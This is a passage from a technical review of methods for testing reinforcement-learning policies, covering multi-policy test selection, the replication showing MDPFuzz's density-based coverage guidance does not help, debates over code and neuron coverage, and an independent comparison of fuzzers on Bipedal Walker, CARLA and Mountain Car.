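A test is most likely to get the top score when the fraction of all policies that fail it is p = (m − 1)/m, where m is the number of selection policies. This fraction is 50% with two selection policies, 80% with five and about 93% with 15. Adding selection policies therefore shifts the suite towards harder tests, though each added policy shifts it less than the one before.

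The same reasoning explains why two selection policies don't necessarily find harder tests than one. A tester who collects a single policy's failures is more likely to pick a test the more policies fail it, and doesn't favor tests of medium difficulty. The single-policy baseline also had an advantage because Betten and colleagues used 19 other policies to confirm that its tests were solvable, which a tester with only one policy couldn't do.

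Whether the method is practical depends on the simulator's speed and on whether the policies already exist. If runs were capped at ten steps, the genetic algorithm's 3 million runs took at most 30 million steps, 15% of the number used to train one policy. Training all 15 selection policies took 3 billion steps. In CARLA, at the speed of Kang and colleagues' random tests, 3 million runs would take more than a year and a half. A search with 15 policies takes 15 times as much computation as a search of the same size with one, so it starts to save computation roughly when 15 later policies use the suite instead of each getting its own search.

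### Hard tests and tests that rank policies

*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) presents RPOSST, an algorithm that runs a set of existing policies on a large pool of tests and picks a few tests for judging later policies. Two years later, Betten and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had used several policies to assess the general value of a test, though RPOSST does something very similar.

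The two methods want different tests. Morrill and colleagues assume that a developer has many policies and needs to decide which one to release. The ideal would be to run each policy on the whole pool and compare the averages, which takes too long. RPOSST looks for a small, weighted set of tests whose result is as close as possible to the result on the whole pool. For policy j, the error is

| Σ_i ŵ_i · A_ij − Σ_i w_i · A_ij |

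where A_ij is policy j's result on test i, w_i is the weight of that test in the full pool, and ŵ_i is its weight in the small set, which is zero for all the tests left out.

Suppose the pool has three tests and the developer can keep only one. Each test is a series of races against one opponent. The numbers below are made-up shares of races won.

| Opponent | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R | Largest error if kept alone |
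|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Strong | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean of all three | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | |

RPOSST would keep the average opponent, whose results come closest to the mean for every policy. MPTCS selects tests that nearly every policy fails but at least one passes, such as the strong opponent. The strong opponent shows that all three policies have trouble with good drivers, but it doesn't distinguish Q from R. A test result gives one bit of information about which policy was tested if half of the policies fail the test, but only about 0.35 bits on average if 14 out of 15 fail it.

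The developer also doesn't know what the next policies will be like or which tests will matter most, so RPOSST treats the choice of tests as a game against an adversary. The adversary receives N random combinations of a policy and a set of weights, and keeps the k on which the small test is least accurate. RPOSST optimises for something close to the worst case when k = 1 and N = 100, and only minimises the average error when k = N.

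Morrill and colleagues tested RPOSST on the racing game Gran Turismo 7, using 43 trained policies and three of the game's own drivers as both players and opponents. RPOSST cut the 46 opponents to two, and races against those two identified the same three strongest drivers as races against all 46. One of the two opponents won about half of its races. The other was weaker. The best policies almost always beat it, and races against it showed which policies were poor. RPOSST chose this pair in 90 of 100 repetitions with different policies held out.

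Two tests are enough to pick the best policy but show little about how it might fail, so MPTCS keeps a whole archive of tests. Most of the evidence on whether the archive helps comes from comparing it with a plain list.

### The archive against the 2,500 hardest tests

Betten and colleagues compared the archive with the 2,500 candidates with the highest difficulty, regardless of how similar they were to each other. They ran the 20 evaluation policies on both suites and measured state coverage by counting the unique observations per test.

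| Game | 2,500 hardest | Archive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 10.6 | 15.0 | +42% |
| Seaquest | 11.3 | 16.2 | +43% |
| Space Invaders | 2.3 | 30.9 | 13 times as many |
| Breakout | 14.4 | 12.2 | −15% |

The archive reached more states in three of the four games. For Breakout, Betten and colleagues suggest that the descriptor may not suit the game or that the 2,500 hardest tests were already varied. Breakout also has three actions and no randomness, which may limit how varied any suite can be.

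They also measured how evenly the passes were spread across the 20 evaluation policies, using the entropy −Σ q_i · ln q_i, where q_i is policy i's share of all passes. The entropy is 0 if one policy makes all the passes and ln 20 ≈ 3.0 if all 20 pass equally often. The passes were more evenly spread with the archive in all four games, although in Breakout they were fairly even with both suites. In Seaquest, a few policies made most of the passes with both suites. The archive's entropy there was 1.6, about the same as if five policies shared all the passes equally.

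Asterix shows what can go wrong without an archive. The 20 evaluation policies failed 95% of their runs on the 2,500 hardest tests, and a single policy made 91% of the passes. That is about 2,275 of the 2,500 passes in 50,000 runs. This policy therefore passed about 91% of the suite, while the other 19 averaged about 12 passes each, or 0.5%.

The difficulty score encourages this. A test scores highest when exactly one selection policy passes it, so if one policy has an unusual behavior that happens to let it pass in a certain situation, the search can collect thousands of versions of that situation. An evaluation policy with the same behavior then passes nearly every test. A developer who ranked the policies by this suite would think one was far better than the rest, although their average rewards in normal play were all between 60 and 75. In the archive, versions of the same situation mostly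 compete for the same few cells, and the passes in Asterix were spread almost evenly across the policies.

However, a suite can spread passes evenly across policies without covering many weaknesses. Suppose all 20 policies pass the same 125 of 2,500 tests and fail the other 2,375. The entropy is then at its maximum, even though every failure could be the same crash. Entropy shows whether a suite favours a few policies. To find out whether different tests expose different weaknesses, a tester could check which tests each policy fails and how much those lists overlap.

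### Short episodes and the coverage gain

Episode length, rather than variety, may explain the coverage figures, because an episode that ends sooner passes through fewer states. A test yields one or two observations if the agent dies on the first step and nine or ten if it dies on the ninth, but either counts as one failure. The 2,500 hardest tests are by definition the ones that make the most selection policies fail early. The archive also keeps easier tests if they are the hardest in their cells, and more policies survive those.

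The size of this effect depends on how Betten and colleagues counted observations. They report them "per test case during the evaluation executions", but don't say whether a run continued after the tenth step or whether an observation that appeared in two tests counted twice. The calculations below assume that runs stopped after ten steps and that observations were counted separately for each test.

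On these assumptions, surviving policies could account for most of the observations counted in Asterix. One evaluation policy survived about 91% of the 2,500 hardest tests, and a ten-step run passes through roughly ten different screens. That policy alone would contribute about nine of the 10.6 observations per test, so the other 19 must have died almost immediately or followed nearly the same path.

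Survivors could also explain the gain in Seaquest. The evaluation policies failed 94.8% of their runs on the archive, so about one policy survived each test. If none survived the 2,500 hardest tests, that one extra surviving run per test could add as many as ten observations, which is more than the difference of 4.9 between the two suites.

If the screen changes at every step, the figure of 2.3 for Space Invaders means that at most about one test in seven can have had a policy that survived. Most of these tests would then start with something about to hit the player, and none of the 20 evaluation policies would get out of the way. The thirteenfold gain would mainly be a difference between episodes that end immediately and episodes that last a little longer.

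If repeated observations counted only once across the whole suite, an average of 2.3 new observations per test would mean that the 2,500 tests are nearly identical, with only 5,750 observations in total. That would be good evidence for the archive, but the averages would also depend on the size of the suites. An archive of only 186 tests would reach the same total with 30.9 observations per test. Betten and colleagues don't report how many cells their archive filled.

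The choice of descriptor also makes the result less surprising. One axis of the grid is the variance between the policies' observations, which is low when an episode ends before the policies have had time to diverge. The archive reserves cells for high-variance tests, which lead to many different observations, so the count of unique observations partly measures the variety that the grid was designed to produce.

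The archive may still have made the suite more varied. The Asterix passes are separate evidence that it did, because episode length doesn't explain why one policy passed nearly all of the hardest tests. To separate variety from length, a tester could count only the observations from failed runs, divide them by the number of steps, and compare equally large samples from the two suites. Counting distinct starting states would be simpler, since every test has exactly one.

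### Solvable tests that no selection policy passes

MPTCS discards every test that all the selection policies fail, even though some of those tests are solvable. This is a serious gap in a method meant to find common weaknesses. Tests that trigger a fault shared by 14 of 15 policies get the highest possible score, but their score drops to zero if the fifteenth policy has the fault too.

Using more selection policies makes this less likely. If 5% of all policies can pass a test, there is a 46% chance (0.95^15) that none of 15 randomly chosen policies can pass it. If 10% can, the chance is 21%. In the 5% case, it would take 59 policies to have a 95% chance of including at least one that can pass. The gain in average difficulty levels off after about 15 policies, but a tester who worries about shared faults has a reason to use more.

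Testers can show that a test is solvable by finding a sequence of actions that passes it, even if no policy does. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* describes a related approach, in which a search algorithm looks for a run that solves the task. The states where the search backtracks are close to danger, so testers start the agent near them to see whether it can escape.

Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the tests no policy passed are unsolvable. For the MinAtar tests, a tester could find out how many by trying every action sequence, because the random key is fixed and a policy only has to survive ten steps. Breakout has three actions, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 sequences. Trying them all takes at most 88,572 simulated steps, since sequences that begin the same way share those steps. The 200 million steps used to train one policy could check about 2,250 Breakout tests.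 Games with six actions have about 60 million sequences, but the search can drop every branch on which the game ends and stop at the first sequence that survives.

A pass can also mislead, because a policy may survive by luck. Suppose that in Asterix 14 policies step left, one steps right, and an enemy happens to appear on the left. The test scores 14/15, although stepping left may be the better move nine times out of ten. The 14 failures are real and repeatable, but they come from the random key, not from a fault in the policies. Rerunning the test with other keys would expose such cases, which don't occur in Breakout.

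### Policies with the same training

The evaluation policies had not been used to select the tests, but they were very similar to the selection policies. Betten and colleagues trained both sets with the same algorithm, script and number of steps, and assigned policies to the two sets alternately so that the sets were about equally strong. *Unlocking the black box*, an account of Betten's research from Simula, the Norwegian institute where he works, attributes the differences between such policies to different random seeds. The experiments therefore show that a suite can be reused for further policies from the same training process, but not how well it would work for policies trained with another algorithm, a larger network or a changed reward.

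The method is meant for developers who use policies left over from earlier stages of their work to test new ones. The new policies usually differ from the old ones, if only because the developers hope they are better. A suite that makes 90% of the old policies fail might be easy for the new ones, and the developers would then have to use stronger policies to select a new suite.

Morrill and colleagues' guarantee carries over to future policies only if these are mixtures of the ones used to build the test. So they recommend including extreme policies, or at least policies from the same kind of training as the future ones, such as copies saved at different points. In a racing game, one training run might produce aggressive drivers and another polite ones, and if the developer doesn't know yet which kind the game will need, the developer should use both to choose the tests. Betten and colleagues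 used only strong policies. Adding weak ones to MPTCS could backfire, because a weak policy fails many easy tests and so raises their difficulty.

A new policy can also have a weakness that none of the selection policies has. Since all the selection policies pass the tests that would reveal this weakness, those tests have a difficulty of zero, and MPTCS will select almost any other test first. If a developer changes the reward and the new Seaquest policy starts ignoring its oxygen level, a suite selected with policies that always surfaced in time may contain no test where this causes a failure. Betten and colleagues see the reusable suite as a check during development, so that common flaws are fixed before final testing. Finding flaws specific to one policy still requires a search that runs that policy.

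## Whether searching for unvisited states finds more failures

The archives described so far use variety to spread tests out, but many fuzzers use it to choose which tests to alter. They keep a test if it takes the policy through states that earlier tests didn't reach, hoping that altered copies of it will lead to more failures. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a fuzzer keeps an input that runs a new part of the program, because a test can't expose a bug in code it never runs.

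Pang and colleagues brought this idea to trained policies with MDPFuzz in 2022, and reported that looking for new states helped it find more crashes. Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the experiments in 2024, in the same study that mapped 4 million Lunar Lander starts, and reached the opposite conclusion.

### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

MDPFuzz alters only the starting state. It doesn't need to see inside the policy or the simulator, only the states each run passes through and the total reward. The procedure is as follows:

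1. Draw random starts for two hours and put them in a pool. For each start, record the total reward, the sensitivity and the density.
2. Pick a parent from the pool, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Alter the parent slightly and run the policy from the new start.
4. If the policy fails, save the new start in a list of failures.
5. If the policy passes, add the new start to the pool when it earned less reward than its parent, or when its density is below a threshold τ.
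6. Return to step 2 until the time is up.

The *sensitivity* of a start is the change in reward after a small random change Δs to the start, divided by the size of that change:

sensitivity = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δs‖

r is the reward from the original start, and r_Δ is the reward from the changed start. If changing a lander's push by 10 units lowers the reward from 200 to 150, the sensitivity is 50/10 = 5. MDPFuzz then picks this start five times as often as one with a sensitivity of 1.

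The density rule in step 5 is the coverage guidance. Without it, the fuzzer keeps a passing test only if it earned less reward than its parent. Comparing this *unguided* version with the *guided* one shows whether looking for new states finds more failures.

### The density of a run

A fuzzer could decide whether a run is new by comparing it with every earlier run. Pang and colleagues timed this in CARLA, where a run had 100 states of 17 numbers each. Checking one new run took 54 seconds against 1,000 earlier runs and 157 seconds against 3,000. MDPFuzz instead fits a statistical model to the earlier runs and calculates how typical the new one is, which takes 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of earlier runs.

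The model is a *Gaussian mixture*, a weighted sum of K bell-shaped curves. It is high where earlier states crowd together and low where there are few. Its height at a state s is the density p(s). MDPFuzz uses two of these mixtures, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Dividing the density of a pair by the density of its first state gives the density of moving from the first state to the second. If each state depends only on the one before it, the density of a run with M states is

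d = p(s₀) · Π p(s_t, s_(t+1)) / p(s_t), with t running from 0 to M − 2

where Π means that all the terms are multiplied together. A low d means that earlier tests rarely produced a run like this one, so MDPFuzz treats it as new.

For example, suppose a run has three states, with p(s₀) = 0.5, p(s₀, s₁) = 0.2, p(s₁) = 0.4 and p(s₁, s₂) = 0.01. Its density is 0.5 · (0.2/0.5) · (0.01/0.4) = 0.005. The first move is common, but the second is rare enough to bring the density below the threshold of 0.01 that Pang and colleagues used.

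MDPFuzz updates the mixtures whenever it finds a new run, so similar runs soon stop counting as new. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, a run has a density of 0.008 when the fuzzer first finds it and 0.048 after the update. The next run like it can enter the pool only if it earns less reward than its parent.

### Why the density is nearly always tiny or huge

A density is not a probability and can be greater than 1. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range 0.1 wide, its density there is 10. The formula multiplies one factor for every state in the run, so even small departures from 1 build up quickly. This table shows the result when all the factors are equal:

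| Size of each factor | 10 states | 100 states | 300 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1.1 | 2.6 | 14,000 | 3 × 10¹² |
| 2 | 1,024 | 1 × 10³⁰ | 2 × 10⁹⁰ |

Pang and colleagues recorded up to 100 states per run in ACAS Xu, an aircraft system, and up to 300 in Bipedal Walker. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most densities were close to either zero or infinity.

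A threshold can still separate the tiny densities from the huge ones, but its exact value hardly matters. If a run's density is the product of 100 equal factors, it is below 0.01 when each factor is below 0.955, and below 1 when each factor is below 1. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 therefore reclassifies only the runs whose factors lie between 0.955 and 1. This fits Mazouni and Gotlieb's finding that thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 made no substantial difference to the number of failures.

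The bigger problem is that d also depends on the units of measurement and the length of the run, which have nothing to do with novelty. Unless the tester rescales the states first, recording one coordinate in centimetres instead of metres divides every factor by 100, which divides the density of a 100-state run by 10²⁰⁰. Long runs tend to look newer than short ones if most factors are below 1, and less new if most are above 1.

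### The original result

Pang and colleagues tested five models, three of them trained with reinforcement learning. Two drove cars in CARLA, and one controlled the robot in Bipedal Walker. The fourth was a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, which steers aircraft away from collisions. The fifth controlled three agents in Coop Navi, a game where they have to reach landmarks without bumping into each other.

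The guided version found between about 80 and 160 crashes per model in 12 hours. The unguided version started from the same pool and found fewer. On ACAS Xu, the two found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. The unguided version then found almost nothing new and soon ran out of starts to alter, while the guided version found another 37 crashes in the remaining eight hours.

Guidance could have this effect because a search that accepts only runs with lower rewards can get stuck, as the maze robots did when Lehman and Stanley scored them by their distance to the goal. Accepting unusual runs as well gives the search other places to continue from.

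Pang and colleagues also concluded that the guidance widened state coverage. They plotted the fitted mixtures for the CARLA driver trained by reinforcement learning, and the guided version's mixture spread over a larger area. However, the plots measure coverage with the same kind of model that guides the search. Dividing the state space into regions and counting how many each version visited would have been a more independent check.

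### Errors in the code

Mazouni and Gotlieb first tried to reproduce these results with the original code. They found that the code differed from the published method in several ways, some of them deliberate.

The most serious errors were in Coop Navi. The program stored references to the starting states instead of copies, so each stored start changed during the episode and the pool filled with final states. Altering a final state usually produces a very short episode. The program also computed the small change needed to measure sensitivity but then reran the unchanged start. In Bipedal Walker, about 20% of the alterations changed nothing, but fixing this made no difference to the results.

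The formula in the code was different too. It capped each ratio p(s_t, s_(t+1))/p(s_t) at 1, which Mazouni and Gotlieb take to be an intended simplification. With the cap, common moves cannot offset rare ones. If p(s₀) is 1, seven moves with a ratio of 0.5 bring d down to 0.008, however typical the rest of the run is. The capped d works more like a count of unusual moves, and there are more opportunities for these in a longer run.

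The code also included an unguided version only for Bipedal Walker, and that version still calculated the densities without using them. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used versions like this. When they removed the calculation, the unguided version needed less than six hours to run as many tests as the guided version ran in 12, except in CARLA. If both versions calculated densities, the comparison would hide this speed advantage. That wouldn't explain why the unguided version found fewer crashes, since the two would have run at about the same speed.

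Pang and colleagues answered questions about the code by email. They confirmed the settings they had used and said they had changed the code afterwards for testing and debugging. They had updated the mixtures with only some of the states in each run, which they defended as a reasonable compromise between speed and accuracy. They also suggested making an unguided version by changing only the condition for adding tests to the pool, which leaves the density calculation in place. They did not explain why the two hours of initial sampling were missing from the code.

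### The same experiment with new code

Mazouni and Gotlieb then reimplemented both versions from the published algorithm. They added three tasks, Lunar Lander, Taxi and Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). They also added random testing, which the original study had not compared with the fuzzers on crash counts.

| | Original code, errors fixed | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 4 | 7 |
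| Budget for each version | 12 hours, or 24 in CARLA | 5,000 tests |
| Repetitions | 3 | 5, or 3 in CARLA |
| Tasks where the guided version found more failures | CARLA | none |

The unguided version found at least as many failures as the guided one in all seven tasks. It found 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on ACAS Xu, although its ACAS Xu results varied a lot between repetitions. Both versions had the same number of tests, so the unguided version's speed doesn't explain these gains.

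Calculating the densities more than doubled the total run time in every task except CARLA, where the simulator is so slow that the calculation adds relatively little time. In the other tasks, a tester could run more than twice as many tests in the same time without the guidance, so the guided version would find less than half as many failures if both versions found them at the same rate per test.

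Poor settings are an unlikely explanation. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of the number of curves in each mixture and the weight given to new runs when updating it. Smaller values seemed to help slightly on some tasks, but no combination clearly justified using the guidance.

The evidence conflicts only for CARLA. With the original code, the guided version found more failures, as Pang and colleagues had reported, but with the new code it found fewer. The two experiments differed in the formula, the method for updating the mixtures and the kind of budget, and each had only three repetitions. The simulator also makes some random choices that testers can't control, such as which way other cars turn at junctions. The capped formula may be a better signal in CARLA than the published one, or the difference may be chance. Running both formulas in the new code would help to show which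 explanation is right.

Mazouni and Gotlieb also work on quality-diversity testing, which competes with MDPFuzz, so they are not entirely neutral. But in this study they compared MDPFuzz only with its own unguided version and random testing, and they released their code. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so the results favour the parts of the fuzzer other than its guidance.

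The exception was Lunar Lander, where all three methods did equally well. This surprised Mazouni and Gotlieb, who had expected a fuzzer to concentrate on the dense corner of failing starts. Part of the reason may be that step 4 of the procedure puts a start that fails during the search into the list of failures instead of the pool. The fuzzer therefore never makes altered copies of it, whereas a failing test in an archive can become a parent.

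They don't establish why the density rule fails to help, but the rule clearly uses runs that could have gone to other starts. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 starts and the rule adds another 1,000 that lead to unusual but safe runs. If all the starts are about equally sensitive, the fuzzer will pick each of the original ones half as often. Each addition also takes at least one extra run to measure its sensitivity. The rule helps only if the unusual runs are close enough to failures to make up for this.

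The guidance also did not clearly produce more varied failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb plotted the failing starts in two dimensions, and the three methods' failures were spread similarly in four tasks. In CARLA and Coop Navi, both fuzzers' failures were concentrated in certain clusters, while random testing's were more spread out. These plots are only rough evidence, especially in CARLA, where they reduce 406 numbers to two.

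### The same dispute over code coverage

Researchers had long disagreed about whether tests that cover more of an ordinary program's code find more faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the developers' own tests for five large Java programs and measured how much code each suite ran. To measure how well each suite found faults, they used a tool to make thousands of small changes to the programs, such as reversing a condition, and counted how many made a test in the suite fail.

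Rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Between coverage and fault detection, it was 0.79 to 0.95 across suites of different sizes, partly because a suite with more tests usually runs more code and detects more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation was always lower. For the date library Joda Time, it fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, and for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

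The fixed budget of 5,000 tests matters in the MDPFuzz replication because a method that runs more tests than another may visit more states and find more failures, even if visiting new states does not help expose them.

The 2014 result did not settle the matter. Of the 12 earlier studies that Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed, eight had found some link between coverage and fault detection that didn't depend on suite size. One of the most recent, by Gopinath and colleagues, compared about 200 Java projects and found that taking size into account didn't improve its predictions. Inozemtseva and Holmes point out that this is hard to interpret because size and coverage are correlated. Holmes and Gopinath later collaborated on a study (Chen et al., 2020) that proposes a way to estimate how likely a suite that meets a given set of coverage goals is to detect a particular fault.

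Inozemtseva and Holmes still recommend coverage for finding under-tested parts of a program. They object to using a fixed level of coverage as a target, because a test suite can reach that level without being good at finding faults.

### Neuron coverage

The argument started again when testers turned to neural networks. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test, and presented it as a much better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits activated only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks, which seemed to leave many neurons for further tests to activate.

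In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) took two algorithms that make small changes to images to fool a network, and added a term that rewards neuron coverage (activating more neurons). They generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks. Neuron coverage had a strong positive correlation with success at fooling the network in only two of 64 results, and a negative correlation in 33. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images. They warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they don't call it useless.

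*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists several other studies of neural networks that similarly found a weak or limited correlation between coverage and either robustness or error detection.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, say that adding a test should never lower a coverage measure, that the order of the tests shouldn't matter, and that the measure should have a known maximum so that testers can tell how much is left to cover. The measure they review, Neural Coverage, is based on how much the neurons' outputs vary and has none of these properties. For example, if two tests give a neuron the outputs +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with the outputs +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure's designers avoid such drops by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the value, but then the result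 depends on which tests come first.

MDPFuzz's density has a similar problem. If two runs are alike, the first counts as new and the second may not. Adding up the densities also doesn't show how much of the state space remains unvisited. The number of filled cells in a fixed grid meets the first two requirements, as long as each test always lands in the same cell. This number can't exceed the total number of cells, although some cells may be impossible to fill.

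Kim and colleagues also point out that a suite of only extreme cases may expose many faults while covering little of the ordinary input space. The unguided fuzzer may produce a similar suite by repeatedly altering tests with low rewards.

### What the replication rules out

The replication refutes the claim that adding tests with a low d to the pool generally helps MDPFuzz find more failures. Mazouni and Gotlieb advise against using this coverage model, but say more research is needed before extending the conclusion to other kinds of coverage guidance.

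Later fuzzers use different signals. CureFuzz, presented in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, trains one neural network to predict the output of another and treats a large error as a sign that a situation is new. The replication tested neither CureFuzz nor SeqDivFuzz, which cuts short repetitive runs. Kang and colleagues tested both, and suggest that SeqDivFuzz found few crashes partly because state coverage is a poor guide to them. MDPFuzz did well in their tests, but they used an updated version because of the replication, so its success isn't evidence for the density rule.

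Searching for novelty sometimes finds more failures, and Novelty Search did so on Bipedal Walker but not on Taxi. Novelty Search compares runs by a few chosen features of behaviour, but MDPFuzz uses every number in every state, so it can count a run as new because of details that are irrelevant to whether the policy fails.

The replication doesn't count against using an archive to keep a test suite varied. Betten and colleagues, for example, used theirs to avoid a suite full of near-identical hard tests, rather than to find as many failures as possible. A tester judging such an archive has to look at how much the failures differ, which Mazouni and Gotlieb examined only in their two-dimensional plots.

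## How archive search compares with other testing methods

Researchers who invent a testing method usually run the experiments that compare it with others, as Mazouni and colleagues did with their archive. Kang and colleagues, who built none of the methods they tested, published a broader comparison in July 2026. They ran archive search, random testing and four other methods for 12 hours each on three tasks, and repeated every run with five random seeds.

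The three tasks were Bipedal Walker, CARLA and Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill within 200 steps. All three policies were fairly reliable. In 1,000 random tests, they failed 1.1% of the time on Mountain Car, 1.6% on Bipedal Walker and 7.2% on CARLA.

A failure counted only if a second, independently trained policy passed the same test, which showed that the failure was avoidable. This rule may disadvantage methods that look for hard tests, because they are more likely to find tests that both policies fail. The effect is probably largest in CARLA, where the second policy failed 2.5% of random tests, compared with none on the other two tasks.

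### The other methods

MDPFuzz, described in the previous section, mostly alters starts for which a small change has a large effect on the reward.

CureFuzz treats a run as new if a neural network trained only on states from earlier runs is bad at predicting a second network's output on it. The second network has fixed random weights. When choosing which tests to alter, CureFuzz gives priority to those with a large prediction error, a low reward, or a final state that changes a lot when the start changes slightly. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* reports that CureFuzz found 658 failures on Bipedal Walker, but only 367 without the two networks, so this measure of novelty seems to have helped.

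SeqDivFuzz stops any run that looks too much like earlier ones. In *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) stop runs that they predict will not fail. They report finding 16.7% to 54.5% more failures than recent fuzzers in the same time.

*Generative Model Based Testing on Decision Making Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that Kang and colleagues call G-Model. It trains a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images, to produce plausible test cases, then steers the model towards tests that end in unfamiliar states.

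### Failures per hour and failures per test

The table shows the averages for the two harder tasks. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the five repetitions.

| Method | Bipedal Walker: tests | Failures | Share failed | CARLA: tests | Failures | Share failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.32% | 1,909 | 291 ± 160 | 15.19% |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.81% | 2,377 | 157 ± 7 | 6.61% |
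| Archive search | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.56% | 2,175 | 195 ± 133 | 9.02% |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.04% | 2,380 | 188 ± 18 | 7.92% |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.14% | 2,217 | 140 ± 58 | 6.33% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.32% | 2,067 | 77 ± 52 | 3.81% |

On Bipedal Walker, archive search found fewer failures in 12 hours than random testing, but each of its tests was three times as likely to fail. In the 5,000-test experiment by Mazouni and colleagues, archive search found only 30% more failures than random testing. The longer run may explain part of the difference between these results, since it gives the search more time to build on the hard tests already found.

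Archive search lost its advantage because it was slow. Its tests took about 0.33 seconds each on average, compared with about 0.10 seconds for random tests. Kang and colleagues don't explain the extra time. Keeping an archive doesn't have to be this slow, because on Mountain Car archive search ran slightly more tests than MDPFuzz.

The extra 0.23 seconds would matter less with a slower simulator. If the overhead and the failure rates stayed the same, archive search would find more failures per hour than random testing once episodes took more than about 0.11 seconds, and more than MDPFuzz once they took more than about 0.28 seconds. With one-second episodes, it would find 2.5 times as many failures per hour as random testing and 1.4 times as many as MDPFuzz.

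CARLA is much slower, at about 18 seconds per test, but the failure rates were different there. MDPFuzz had the most failures and the highest failure rate per test. Archive search came second, with an average of 38 more failures than random testing, but its results varied so much that the standard error of its mean is about 59. Five runs this uneven are not enough to show that guided search becomes more useful as tasks get harder, which is how Kang and colleagues interpret archive search's second place. MDPFuzz's lead over random testing is larger, at 134 failures, but its runs were also very uneven.

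On Mountain Car, the three leading methods found similar numbers of failures, with 5,861 for MDPFuzz, 5,731 for random testing and 5,455 for archive search. Across all three tasks, the difference in failure counts between archive search and random testing was not statistically significant.

Archive search found failures earlier than random testing on Bipedal Walker. Kang and colleagues measured the area under the curve of failures found over time, which was 54,275 for archive search and 48,439 for random testing. Dividing by 12 hours gives an average running total of about 4,520 failures for archive search and 4,040 for random testing. Archive search finished with the lower total, so it must have been ahead earlier and then slowed down. It may have slowed because only new failures count, and a search that keeps altering the same hard tests increasingly repeats itself. A tester with less than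 12 hours might therefore have done better with archive search.

The low totals for CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz are partly due to how quickly these methods discard starts. Both ran out of starts to alter within four hours on Mountain Car and within eight on Bipedal Walker. CureFuzz began with 1,000 starts on Bipedal Walker and found exactly 1,000 failures in every repetition, so it probably dropped each start after finding one failure from it. SeqDivFuzz also spent so long comparing runs that it completed only a sixtieth as many tests as random testing. It stops some episodes early, but this saves little time when a whole episode takes a tenth of a second.

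### Which version of MDPFuzz won

MDPFuzz found the most failures on all three tasks, but Kang and colleagues don't explicitly say whether the version they tested still searched for unvisited states. They introduce MDPFuzz as a method that measures coverage with Gaussian mixtures. They then cite the replication by Mazouni and Gotlieb, in which the version without coverage guidance mostly did better, and say they therefore used the "updated version". Later they describe its guidance as lightweight and based on sensitivity.

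The number of tests that Kang and colleagues' version of MDPFuzz ran strongly suggests that its coverage guidance was turned off. In the replication, calculating the densities more than doubled the run time on every task except CARLA, so a guided version should have run fewer than half as many tests as random testing. But their version ran 81% as many on Bipedal Walker and 71% as many on Mountain Car. In the CureFuzz experiments, the original MDPFuzz needed 0.97 seconds per test on Bipedal Walker just for its own calculations, which would limit it to about 44,500 tests in 12 hours. Kang and colleagues' version ran eight times as many, and faster hardware is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

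In its developers' experiments on Bipedal Walker, CureFuzz found 658 failures and the original MDPFuzz found 126. In the independent comparison, CureFuzz found 1,000 and the updated MDPFuzz found 11,945. The choice of MDPFuzz version probably also explains much of this reversal. The strongest competitor to archive search therefore seems to be a simple fuzzer that alters sensitive starts and keeps the altered starts that earn less reward.

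### How many kinds of failure

Kang and colleagues counted kinds of failure with a method from *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025). The method compresses the record of each failing run into a few numbers and sorts the runs into clusters. It accepts a larger number of clusters only if this improves a standard measure of cluster separation by at least 20%.

| Method | Behaviour clusters, Bipedal Walker | Behaviour clusters, CARLA |
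|---|---|---|
| Archive search | 16.4 ± 2.1 | 4.2 ± 2.8 |
| Random testing | 15.8 ± 2.4 | 6.2 ± 0.4 |
| MDPFuzz | 13.0 ± 1.2 | 2.0 ± 0 |
| G-Model | 2.0 ± 0 | 10.4 ± 2.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.0 ± 0 | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 ± 0 | 7.4 ± 5.3 |

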